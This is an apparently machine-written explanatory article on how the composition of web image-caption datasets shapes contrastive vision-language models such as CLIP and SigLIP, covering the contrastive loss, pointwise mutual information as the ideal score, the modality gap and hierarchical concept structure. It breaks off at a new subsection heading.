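# How Data-Set Composition Shapes Salience and Proximity in Contrastive Vision-Language Models

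## How contrastive models learn from web images, and what is claimed about their data

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for texts, that converts both into the same numerical form to measure how well they match. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. People use CLIP and its successors to search photo collections by description, sort images into categories and clean up data for training other models. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network to convert a user's prompt into numbers.

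Contrastive vision-language models learn from images and the text that already accompanies them on the web, not from labels written for training. The collections range from hundreds of millions of pairs to billions, and their make-up depends on which images people chose to put online and what words they put next to them. Computer scientists, and lately scholars of digital art, ask how much of that make-up survives in the finished model, and in what form.

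CLIP's basic design is still in use. Mistral AI's *Clipstral* (November 2026) describes a new model with two separate networks and the same training objective as CLIP. The new model learned from a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs. Its developers compared it with 13 other models from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba, most of them also descendants of CLIP.

### Two encoders and a table of scores

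Each of the two networks is an encoder, which turns an input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In OpenAI's CLIP models, the list has between 512 and 1,024 numbers. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers call this the embedding space or latent space, and images and texts share it. CLIP scales every arrow to length 1, so embeddings differ only in direction.

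The matching score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For an image embedding *v* and a text embedding *t*, both of length 1, this cosine similarity takes nothing more than multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

$$\cos(v,t) = v \cdot t = v_1t_1 + v_2t_2 + \dots + v_dt_d$$

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

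Before training, the arrows point in arbitrary directions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, trained the encoders on a matching task. Each training step encodes a batch of N image-text pairs and scores every image against every text, producing a table with N rows and N columns. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N cells are mismatches. The step then adjusts both encoders slightly so that the diagonal scores rise relative to the rest, and the next step uses another batch. *Clipstral* used about 150,000 pairs per step, which gives a table of about 22.5 billion cells, of which about 150,000 are matches.

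Google's SigLIP models use the same two-encoder design as CLIP but a different training objective. CLIP's objective treats each row and each column of the table as a multiple-choice problem with one right answer. SigLIP's objective, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), treats each cell as a separate yes-or-no question about whether that image and text belong together.

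In either version, the only evidence that a text matches an image is that they appeared together on a web page, and no cell in the table records what the image shows. If a photograph of a dog appeared with the text "Summer 2014", training pushes the photograph towards that text. Mismatches are also presumed. A batch of 150,000 pairs will include many dogs, and the table marks each dog's caption as wrong for all the others, even where it would fit.

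### Zero-shot classification

Older image classifiers needed labelled examples of every category and could return only those categories. With CLIP, a user writes the categories as captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. CLIP became famous for its jump in performance. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) recount in *LAION-5B* that CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, from the previous best of 11.5% to 76.2%.

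Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.22 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.15 with "a photo of a toaster". To turn these scores into probabilities, the software multiplies each one by a scale factor (say 100), raises *e* to that power and divides by the total for all three captions. This operation is called softmax. Although the dog and cat scores differ by only 0.05, the dog caption gets a probability of 99.3%, the cat caption 0.7% and the toaster caption almost zero.

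Removing the dog caption from the list raises the probability of "a photo of a cat" to 99.9%, although the photograph and the other two scores have not changed. Radford and colleagues listed among CLIP's limitations that it can choose only among the concepts the user supplies. Each probability is a share over a particular list, so comparing two models requires giving them the same list. The same goes for SigLIP. Its training treats every cell separately, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically turn its scores into probabilities with a softmax over the candidate captions, as with CLIP.

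The low cosines in the example are realistic. A caption that fits an image well rarely scores near 1 in CLIP, and for the LAION data sets a cosine of about 0.3 was enough to count as a match. A raw cosine therefore means little by itself, and two embeddings are "close" if they are close compared with other embeddings in the same model.

### Where the pairs come from

Most of the texts are alt-text, which a web page's code can attach to an image. Alt-text is meant to appear when the image cannot load and to be read aloud by screen readers for blind users. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something useless such as "blank". Search engines also use alt-text, so many site owners write it to rank higher in search results and care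 less about accuracy.

Groups outside the large companies usually get alt-text in bulk from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying the web since 2008. In 2022, each of its roughly monthly snapshots held around 3 billion pages. A program can search the page code for every image that has alt-text and store the image's link with that text. The main collections differ in how they select from the resulting pairs.

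| Data set | Maker | Size | How pairs get in | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText (2021) | OpenAI | about 400 million pairs | text matches one of about 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query | no |
| LAION-400M (2021) | LAION, a German non-profit | about 400 million pairs | alt-text from Common Crawl that OpenAI's CLIP scores as a match | yes, as links and captions |
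| LAION-5B (2022) | LAION | 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion in English | the same method on more pages | yes, as links and captions; LAION withdrew it in 2023 and later issued a cleaned version |
| CommonPool (2023) | DataComp, a research consortium | 12.8 billion pairs | alt-text from Common Crawl, minus unsafe material and copies of test images | yes, as links and captions |
| DataComp-1B (2023) | DataComp | 1.4 billion pairs | the best filters the group found for CommonPool | yes, as links and captions |
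| WebLI (2022) | Google | 10 billion images, 12 billion alt-texts | public web pages in 109 languages | no |

WebImageText is the most influential of these and the hardest to study, because OpenAI published the model but never the data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the set as unreleased and LAION as the usual substitute. OpenAI did describe part of the collection method. Radford and colleagues built their query list from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, the titles of much-searched articles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. They capped each query at 20,000 pairs, but 400 million pairs over 500,000 queries averages only 800 per query, so the cap must have trimmed the most popular concepts and left most others unaffected. Researchers at Meta later rebuilt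 this procedure on Common Crawl. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) includes their data and models, called MetaCLIP, among those it examines.

Google's WebLI is also closed, but it is better documented than some accounts suggest. *PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives its size and languages and includes a datasheet, which states that Google will not distribute the set to third parties. Two models trained on WebLI may still have learned from different data. The first SigLIP models used only the English pairs. *SigLIP 2* (2025) took 90% of its pairs from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages, then applied a further filter to reduce biases in how the data represent people.

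### What open data made possible

A researcher can find that CLIP is bad at recognising some flower, but without access to the training data cannot look up how many pictures of that flower it learned from. This was the general situation until 2021. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) noted that none of the known image-text datasets of this size, which ranged from 400 million pairs to around a billion, was public. A year later, *LAION-5B* criticised the way research had "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs".

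The LAION releases changed this because they list every pair. For each pair, the LAION-5B files give the image link, the caption, the image size, the cosine similarity that CLIP assigned, and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content. A researcher can count the captions that contain "zebra", look at their images, or remove the zebras and train a new model. LAION's team also trained CLIP models on LAION-400M with OpenCLIP, an open-source training program, and these matched or came close to OpenAI's models on a range of tests. Findings about the open models are therefore plausible guides to OpenAI's CLIP, but anyone who wants to explain its behaviour by the frequency of zebras still has to take the count from an open dataset and assume that WebImageText was similar.

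*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison of data sets a controlled experiment. It fixed the training code and computing budget, let participants change only the training pairs, and scored every resulting model on the same 38 tests. The smallest version takes about four hours on one processor, so a university group can repeat it. The paper also compares four models with the same type of image encoder, the same amount of computation and the same 13 billion training examples seen (repeats included). On ImageNet, the model trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8%, the one trained on the English part of LAION-5B 73.1%, OpenAI's 75.5% and the one trained on DataComp-1B 79.2%. The choice of data changed accuracy by more than six points, and the largest set did not produce the most accurate model. These results show that the data affect a model even when the training method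 is fixed, but overall accuracy does not show which concepts gained or which ended up close together.

Open datasets also shrink, because they consist of links to images and some of those images disappear. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool, so nearly a third had disappeared after three years. The index still contains the captions, so researchers can still count words, but nobody can now repeat an early training run on exactly the same images.

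### Training sets as quasi-archives

In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) compares how OpenAI's CLIP, a LAION-trained OpenCLIP model and SigLIP rate 301 works of art, and finds large disagreements. To explain them, he hypothesizes that training sets work as "quasi-archives". In his account, they influence which concepts stand out, which are probable and which end up "proximate", or close together, in the latent space, but they do not fix what can be said.

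Boisnard takes the word "archive" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a period's rules of formation, the regularities that govern which statements appear, which subjects go together and which things go unmentioned. Nobody needs to have written these rules down or noticed them. Boisnard looks for their equivalent in the "regularities, co-occurrences, and systematic exclusions" of a training set, and holds that CLIP models learn these rules rather than the contents themselves.

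Suppose that web captions for lighthouses usually mention the sea and hardly ever the brickwork. A model that only stored its training examples could handle only the lighthouses among them, whereas a model that had learned this pattern would place a new photograph of a lighthouse near texts about the sea, perhaps even if the lighthouse stood in a field forty miles inland. The caption "old brick tower in a field" could still get a fair score for that photograph, but it would start at a disadvantage.

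The hypothesis conflicts with two other views. The first is that a model cannot handle anything outside its training data. The second, which Boisnard attributes to the artist Grégory Chatonsky, is that latent space is a kind of commons whose politics always remains open. Boisnard objects that this treats the space as equally undecided everywhere and in every model, whereas the three models he tested lean in different directions.

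The hypothesis also has an internal problem. Boisnard distinguishes "emergent bias" from ordinary statistical bias by saying that one cannot trace it directly to the distributions in the data, but regularities and co-occurrences *are* distributions in the data. If the effects come from them, counting should reveal at least part of the link, but if counting could never reveal it, there is little reason to blame the training set rather than, say, SigLIP's different objective. Boisnard grants that his comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. He partly answers the objection by writing that the biases are in principle contained in the network's weights and the training distributions, and are only too tangled to compute in practice. On that reading, the hypothesis makes predictions that people with access to open data can check.

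### What would count as a test

If training sets make some concepts more probable than others, the simplest prediction is that a model will do better with concepts that appear in more image-caption pairs. To test this, a researcher can count the pairs for each concept, have the model match images of many concepts to one fixed list of candidate captions, and check whether accuracy rises with the count. A correlation would not fully establish that frequency is the cause, because rare things may also be harder to tell apart (many rare birds look like other rare birds). A stronger test is to add or remove pairs and retrain the model.

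The hypothesis about proximity predicts that things that often appear together will have similar embeddings. Raw counts are misleading here because common words often appear together by chance. Suppose "bride" and "ring" each appear in 1% of captions. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, that is twenty times the rate expected by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). The same calculation works for a word in the caption and an object in the image, but those co-occurrences have to be counted separately. If high PMI did not go with high cosine similarity, that would count against this part of the hypothesis. Boisnard himself warns against reading too much into the geometry, because closeness between embeddings is a fact about angles, and calling the two images similar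 is an interpretation that depends on regularities in the training set.

Exclusions are harder to measure because there is nothing to count. Some things are visible in pictures, but captions seldom mention them. If the hypothesis is right, these things should lack salience, meaning they carry little weight in the image's embedding relative to the other things in the picture, even when they fill half the frame. Other material never reaches the model because a filter removed the image-caption pair. DataComp's set-up allows a direct check of this second kind of exclusion. Researchers can train one model on the pool before filtering and another on what remains, keep everything else the same, and see where the models differ.

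The negative half of the hypothesis is that the data do not determine what can be said. Taken literally, this hardly applies to CLIP, which outputs only scores that someone can use to make a ranking. CLIP can score any text, including gibberish, so the literal claim is trivially true. Pictures and sentences come only from larger systems that contain an encoder and have training data of their own. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so a cliché in one of its images may come as much from the generator's training as from CLIP's.

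A useful test is whether a model's scores are still correct for combinations and styles missing from its training set. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues tested the model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found almost no similar images in its training data. CLIP named 88% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. A very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels of labelled digits did better.

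## How training turns co-occurrence into distance

Data-set composition can determine which images and captions lie close together only if training converts co-occurrence counts into angles between their embeddings. The encoders receive only batches of pairs, not the counts themselves. But for any given collection of pairs, one can work out which scores would be best under CLIP's objective, and these depend on how much more often an image and a caption occur together than chance would predict.

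### The contrastive loss

Training works by reducing a single number, the loss. For a batch of N image-text pairs, CLIP's loss (the symmetric InfoNCE loss) is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot t_k/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{v_k\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image, $t_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $k$ runs over all N pairs in the batch. Every embedding has length 1, so each product $v_i\cdot t_k$ is a cosine similarity. The temperature, τ, divides every cosine before the softmax. It is the inverse of the scale factor in the zero-shot example, so a scale factor of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. CLIP learns its temperature during training, but in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* OpenAI capped the scale factor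 at 100.

The first fraction, taken over a row of the score table, is the share that an image's own caption receives in a softmax over all N captions. The second, taken over a column, is the share that a caption's own image receives in a softmax over all N images. The smaller the share, the more it adds to the loss, and a share of 1 adds nothing. If all scores were equal, every share would be 1/N, and with OpenAI's batches of 32,768 pairs the loss would be about 10.4.

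The temperature controls how sharply a caption's probability falls as its score drops. In the zero-shot example, the cat caption scored 0.05 below the dog caption and got less than 1% of the probability. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its probability would have been 61% of the dog caption's. At low temperatures, nearly all the push on an image during training therefore comes from the few wrong captions that score about as well as the right one.

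### Why the ideal score is pointwise mutual information

Each row of the table poses the task of guessing which of N captions came with an image x, and *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to guess. The correct caption is a draw from p(c|x), the distribution of captions for that image. The others came from unrelated pairs, so they are draws from p(c), the distribution of captions in the whole data set.

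A player who knew all these frequencies would use Bayes' rule. If caption i is the right one, the probability of the whole line-up is p(c_i|x) multiplied by p(c_j) for each of the other captions. Dividing by the product of *all* the p(c_j), which is the same whichever caption is right, leaves just p(c_i|x)/p(c_i). So the correct probability for caption i is

$$P(i \text{ is right}) = \frac{p(c_i|x)/p(c_i)}{\sum_{k} p(c_k|x)/p(c_k)}$$

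CLIP's probability for the same caption has the same form, with $e^{f(x,c_i)/\tau}$ in place of the ratio, where f is the cosine similarity. A loss of this kind is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the correct ones. The exponential must therefore be proportional to the ratio, and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{f(x,c)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{p(c|x)}{p(c)} + b(x) = \ln\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} + b(x)$$

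The logarithm on the right is the PMI of the image and the caption. The offset b(x) can take any value for each image, because it is the same for every caption and so cancels out of the softmax.

The columns of the table give the same result with the roles reversed, so the offset may depend on the caption but not on the image. Because the same score must work for both rows and columns, the offset must be the same everywhere. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states that, for the full symmetric loss with very large batches, the best possible score is PMI plus a constant.

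*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed a version of this result for words years before CLIP. The paper analysed word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector. Training raises the dot product of two vectors when their words occur near each other in a text, and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. If the program draws k random pairs for every real one, a given pair appears as a real example as often as it occurs in the text, and as a random example k times as often as chance predicts. The optimal dot product is the logarithm of the ratio of real to random occurrences, which equals PMI minus ln k.

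Levy and Goldberg describe this as factorizing a matrix. The matrix is a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbouring word, and the shifted PMI in each cell. Training fits short vectors so that their products reproduce the table, without writing it out. In CLIP's table, the rows are images and the columns are whole captions (the PMI between two words in the same caption is a different quantity). The comparison is now common enough that *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (Baade, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting point for a new method, which estimates PMI with a generative model and trains image embeddings to match those estimates directly.

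### A worked example

Suppose a data set has 1,000 image-text pairs, and each image shows either a beach or an office. For simplicity, we ignore differences among the beaches and among the offices.

| | "surfer" | "meeting" | other captions | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach images | 90 | 0 | 110 | 200 |
| Office images | 10 | 300 | 490 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |

"Surfer" appears in 10% of captions and beaches appear in 20% of images, so by chance we would expect 2% of pairs, or 20, to combine the two. The data set has 90 such pairs, 4.5 times as many, so the PMI for "surfer" and a beach is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or 1.50. The PMI is −2.08 for "surfer" and an office, 0.22 for "meeting" and an office, and minus infinity for "meeting" and a beach.

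The most common pair in the table is a meeting in an office, with 300 examples, yet its ideal score is far below that of a surfer on a beach, which has 90. Offices make up 80% of the images, so even a caption that people use only for offices can appear with them at most 1.25 times as often as chance predicts. Each of the ten examples of a surfer in an office pulls "surfer" towards offices when it comes up in training, but chance predicts 80 such examples, so on balance training pushes the two apart.

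Training pushes two concepts apart most strongly when they never appear together. We would expect 60 meetings on beaches by chance and there are none, so the ideal score is minus infinity. PMI is a crude measure here, because it would also be minus infinity for a rare caption expected only once by chance, where a count of zero means almost nothing. Levy and Goldberg mention a common remedy, adding a small fake count to every cell.

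Suppose the collector in the example instead gathers 800 beaches and 200 offices, and people caption each kind of image just as before. The PMI of "surfer" and a beach falls from 1.50 to 0.22, and that of "meeting" and an office rises from 0.22 to 1.61. "Surfer" now stands out much less on a beach photograph because the word is more common across the data set. Its PMI with an office has fallen by the same amount, so the difference between its PMI with a beach and its PMI with an office is unchanged. Changing the mix of images can thus change how captions rank for a given image while leaving the ranking of images for a given caption the same.

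The probabilities from zero-shot classification are therefore not caption frequencies, even in an ideal model. Given an office photograph and a choice between "surfer" and "meeting", a softmax over the ideal scores gives "meeting" 91%, but 97% of the office images with either caption in the original data have "meeting". The figures differ because the softmax treats the two captions as equally common overall. Adding the logarithm of each caption's overall frequency to its score recovers the real frequencies, and Uesaka and colleagues build this correction into the classifier they analyse. An ideal model does not put a concept at a disadvantage for being rare, so if CLIP does badly on rare concepts, the cause is some difference between real models and the ideal.

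### Where real models fall short

A cosine cannot go below −1 and the scale factor is at most 100, so a score cannot go below −100 or reach minus infinity. This range is wide enough for finite ideal scores. For example, the ideal scores of "surfer" for a beach and for an office differ by 3.58, which at a temperature of 0.01 is a difference in cosine of only 0.036.

*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that representation learning cannot depend on learning PMI, because the similarity function cannot span PMI's range of values. It adds that closer estimates of mutual information (the average PMI) do not seem to give better embeddings. But the argument concerns models that learn from altered copies of the same image, where almost every other pairing has a PMI of minus infinity, whereas a caption such as "dog" fits many images and has a finite PMI with each of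 them. The argument is good evidence that a useful embedding need not reproduce PMI, but it does not show that CLIP's loss pushes embeddings towards anything other than PMI.

The number of dimensions sets another limit. Uesaka and colleagues describe it using the rank of the PMI table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Embeddings with d dimensions can only produce score tables of rank at most d, or d + 1 with the constant. The beach table is small enough to fit easily. A table for hundreds of millions of different images and captions may have a far higher rank than the 512 to 1,024 dimensions of OpenAI's models allow, in which case some scores have to be wrong.

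Levy and Goldberg point out that in word2vec, an error on a frequent pair adds more to the loss than an error on a rare one, so when dimensions are limited, training favors the frequent pairs. Their models, trained on Wikipedia with one random pair per real pair, missed the best value of the objective by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. CLIP's loss is also an average over the pairs in the data, so frequent material should have a similar advantage, although their proof does not cover CLIP.

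The practical effect of the rank limit is less clear. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each embedding with a set of weighted points and compared the sets with a formula that isn't subject to the limit. In models trained on the small Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, this raised the average accuracy of simple classifiers built on the image embeddings from 67.0% to 68.2%. But a version that used the weighted points with an ordinary dot product, and so was still subject to the limit, had no worse zero-shot accuracy (27.3% against 27.0%).

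The argument from Bayes' rule works for a batch of any size, so small batches do not change the training target, but they do make some comparisons rare. Suppose one caption in a million names a particular species of warbler. When a photograph of a similar warbler appears in a batch of 32,768, the batch has only a 3% chance of containing a caption for the first species, and without one, nothing in that step teaches the model to tell the two apart. Even in *Clipstral*'s batches of about 150,000, the chance is only 14%. Yet bigger batches soon stop helping on standard tests. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* tested batches of up to a million pairs and found that about 32,000 was enough.

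A model can also pick the right caption out of the batch with very little information. If "surfer" is enough, the model gains little from encoding the colour of the surfboard. Baade and colleagues call this feature suppression, and describe contrastive embeddings that identify the main object well but lose the layout of the scene.

The most important departure from the ideal is that real data have no ready-made groups such as "beach images". Most photographs in a web collection appear once, with one caption. Taken literally, the counts would give each of 400 million unique pairs a PMI of about 19.8 (the natural logarithm of 400 million) and every other combination a PMI of minus infinity. A model that reproduced these values would have memorized its data and be useless for anything else.

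CLIP encodes every image with the same weights, so when training pulls one beach photograph towards "surfer", photographs with similar sand and waves move with it. The encoder in effect groups similar images. This grouping also reduces the effect of pairs missing from the data. A photograph of people in suits around a table on the sand resembles photographs of office meetings, so "meeting" may score well on it even though the data contain no beach photograph captioned "meeting". The worked example therefore indicates the direction in which the data push the embeddings, but how far that effect spreads depends on which images the encoder treats as similar.

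Lin and colleagues represent these failings as an error term added to the ideal score. They warn that the error matters most when scores are low, because there is little real signal to outweigh it. The ranking of captions that all fit an image badly may therefore be meaningless.

### SigLIP's yes-or-no version

*BiCLIP* describes how SigLIP makes each yes-or-no decision. SigLIP multiplies the cosine by a learned scale, adds a learned constant, and converts the result, s, into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−s). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for a true pair, and the negative logarithm of one minus that probability for a mismatch.

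Each image has one true caption in the batch and N − 1 wrong ones, which is the same as drawing N − 1 random pairs for every real one. By Levy and Goldberg's argument, the ideal score is therefore PMI minus ln(N − 1), and the learned constant can absorb the ln(N − 1). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) derives PMI plus an offset for a general family of models that learn to tell true pairs from random ones. The derivation is part of its argument that different models are converging on similar representations.

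Because of the shift, SigLIP's raw probability can be very low even when a caption fits. With a batch of 32,768, the ideal probability for "surfer" and a beach photograph is 0.014%, because thousands of other captions in the batch also read "surfer" and only one of them can be the photograph's own. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that these probabilities also need not add up to 100% over a list of captions.

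Both objectives have the same ideal up to a constant, so there is no reason to expect the change of objective alone to produce the differences Boisnard found between SigLIP and the CLIP models. It could still cause some of them if SigLIP falls short of the ideal in a different way than CLIP does. The sigmoid loss works better with small batches, for instance, so the two kinds of model clearly learn differently.

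### The modality gap

The constant in the ideal score visibly affects the geometry. CLIP's loss compares captions with each other and images with each other, so shifting every image-text cosine by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Matching pairs could therefore have cosines near 0.3 or near 0.9 with the same loss, as long as all the other cosines shifted equally. In practice their cosines are low, because images and texts occupy separate regions of the space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of input, such as image or text. SigLIP models also have a modality gap.

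A model can match images with captions even if it keeps their embeddings apart. For example, every image could have the value 0.8 in one dimension where all texts have 0, and every text could have 0.8 in another dimension where all images have 0. The remaining dimensions encode meaning. Since each embedding has length 1, these dimensions can contribute at most 0.36 to a cosine, so a perfectly matching image and caption score 0.36. Two images with nothing in common in meaning score 0.64 because they share the image dimension. Image-caption pairs are still ranked correctly.

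Real models resemble this construction. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that most embedding dimensions have nearly the same average for images and texts, but a few differ greatly. They also found that two dimensions are enough to separate images from texts perfectly.

Image-text cosines from the same model can therefore be compared with each other, but not with cosines between two texts or two images. Jina AI's *The What and Why of Text-Image Modality Gap in CLIP Models* gives an example: the text "this is an apple" should match a picture of an apple better than it matches a text about oranges, but CLIP-style models do not reliably produce this result. This gives articles an unfair advantage over pictures when someone searches a mixed collection with a written query.

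Two concepts with similar image embeddings do not necessarily have similar text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues took the classes of several image collections and, for each class, ranked the other classes by similarity, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. In most of the collections, about half of all pairs of neighbours were in a different order in the two rankings, as would be expected if the rankings were unrelated. In a collection with only ten classes, the share for CLIP was lower, at 34%. A claim that a model places two concepts close together should therefore specify whether it means two images, two texts, or an image and a text.

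Researchers disagree about why the gap arises. Liang and colleagues traced it to the start of training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and this cone differs between the two networks. The contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart at a distance that depends on the temperature. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the loss itself, because the gap remained in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also attributes it to the loss, because moving all images away from all texts is an easy way to lower the scores of mismatched pairs. It proposes drawing the mismatched examples from both images and texts. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes another account, in which the loss contains a repulsion between the overall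 distributions of images and texts.

Schrodi and colleagues trace the main cause to the data. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot determine which parts the caption will mention. This limits how close matching pairs can get. Once they reach that limit, the loss can fall further only if mismatched pairs move apart. Every mismatched pair in CLIP's table consists of an image and a text, so this pushes images as a group away from texts as a group.

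To test this, they made a set of images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, then changed only how many of those attributes the captions mentioned. The more complete the captions, the smaller the gap. When the captions mentioned every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the starting cones cause it. They then trained three models on the 12 million pairs of Conceptual 12M, with the captions whole, cut to a half, or cut to a quarter. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. This is the best evidence available on the question, because only the captions changed. It conflicts with *It's Not a Modality Gap* on whether the loss would create a gap without any contribution from the data, but not on whether the data affect the gap's size.

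The temperature affects the gap too. In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024), raising it steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 during training narrowed the gap and improved image-text search. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that temperature and the gap are linked because incomplete captions make the right answer uncertain, and a model can make its predictions less certain either by raising the temperature or by moving matching pairs further apart. When they continued training a model on quarter-length captions with its temperature frozen, the gap grew more than when the temperature could adjust.

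Shifting the images onto the texts after training does not work well as a remedy for the gap between them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that attempts to narrow the gap in finished models may make them perform worse. One likely reason is that images and texts differ in neighbour order, which a shift does not correct.

### Labradors, dogs and animals

Training on many pairs can also produce structure that no single pair contains. People may caption a photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The caption "dog" therefore occurs with labradors, corgis and poodles, and training pulls its embedding towards the middle of their image embeddings. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask whether this is how CLIP learns to arrange concepts in a hierarchy,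 although its objective doesn't specify one.

They call an arrangement hierarchically separated if every general concept is closer to each of its own subtypes than to anything on another branch. For example, "dog" should have a higher cosine similarity with "labrador" and "corgi" than with "cat" or "teapot". Its own ancestors, such as "animal", are excluded from the comparison. The violation rate for "dog" is the percentage of concepts on other branches that are at least as close to it as its least similar subtype, with an allowance for outliers. They used the ImageNet categories and the WordNet noun hierarchy, and averaged each concept's images to represent it on the image side.

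| Image representation | Violation rate | Rate with the hierarchy shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels contain no caption information, yet their violation rate is about a third of that for random vectors and about half of that for their own shuffled hierarchy. An untrained encoder keeps this order almost intact. Some of the structure in CLIP's space therefore comes from what things look like rather than from how web pages pair images with words. Nguyen and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but similar animals tend to have similar shapes and appear against similar backgrounds. Finding "labrador" near "corgi" in a trained model thus does not prove that captions caused their proximity.

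Training still cuts the violation rate for images from 27.9% to 2.95%. The text encoder's low violation rates come almost entirely from training. Before training, its rates are high at all levels of the hierarchy, because nothing in the spelling of "corgi" and "labrador" makes them alike.

To explain how the texts acquire their order, the analysis holds the image embeddings fixed and solves for the best text embeddings. With a simplified contrastive loss, the exact solution for a caption points towards the average of all images with that caption, minus some multiple of the average of all images in the data set. In the beach example, the average "surfer" image is nine parts beach to one part office, while the average image overall is two parts beach to eight parts office. Subtracting the overall average once leaves an arrow that points towards beaches and equally strongly away from offices.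 As in the PMI calculation, the result depends on how a caption's images differ from the typical image. The subtraction also moves every text embedding away from the centre of the images, which offers another reason for the modality gap.

The paper uses this solution to prove that the violation rate for each text concept is no higher than the share of violations and near-violations on the image side, so well-arranged images lead to well-arranged texts. The proof assumes that the image embeddings are fixed, that each caption covers its subtypes evenly (so "dog" goes with as many corgis as labradors), and that a penalty on long embeddings replaces CLIP's rule that all have length 1. For CLIP's own loss, the proof requires a large penalty, although in simulations the order also carried over with a small one. Because the image embeddings are fixed, the theory cannot explain why training improves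 the image side so much.

One of their simulations comes close to testing co-occurrence directly. They shuffled which images went with the broader captions but used each caption as often as before, and the violation rate for texts rose substantially. The arrangement therefore depends on which images a word accompanies, not just on how often the word appears.

A caption's frequency determines how much of the average image the solution subtracts from its embedding. In the formula for CLIP's loss under a large penalty, the multiple subtracted is 1 for a caption of average frequency, about 0.55 for one that is ten times as common, and 5.5 for one that is ten times as rare. A rare caption's embedding therefore depends more on the subtracted average and less on the caption's own images. Concepts that no caption mentions all receive the same embedding, because only the subtraction is left. A real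 text encoder would still give "saluki" and "samovar" different embeddings, because it builds unfamiliar words from familiar fragments, but those embeddings would not necessarily reflect what salukis and samovars look like.

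## How often a concept appears

In an ideal contrastive model, a rare caption would be at no disadvantage, because PMI divides out how common each caption is. But real models do worse on rare concepts, on average. Researchers dispute how much of this is due to rarity itself, and the answer depends partly on how one counts a concept's appearances.

### Counting a concept

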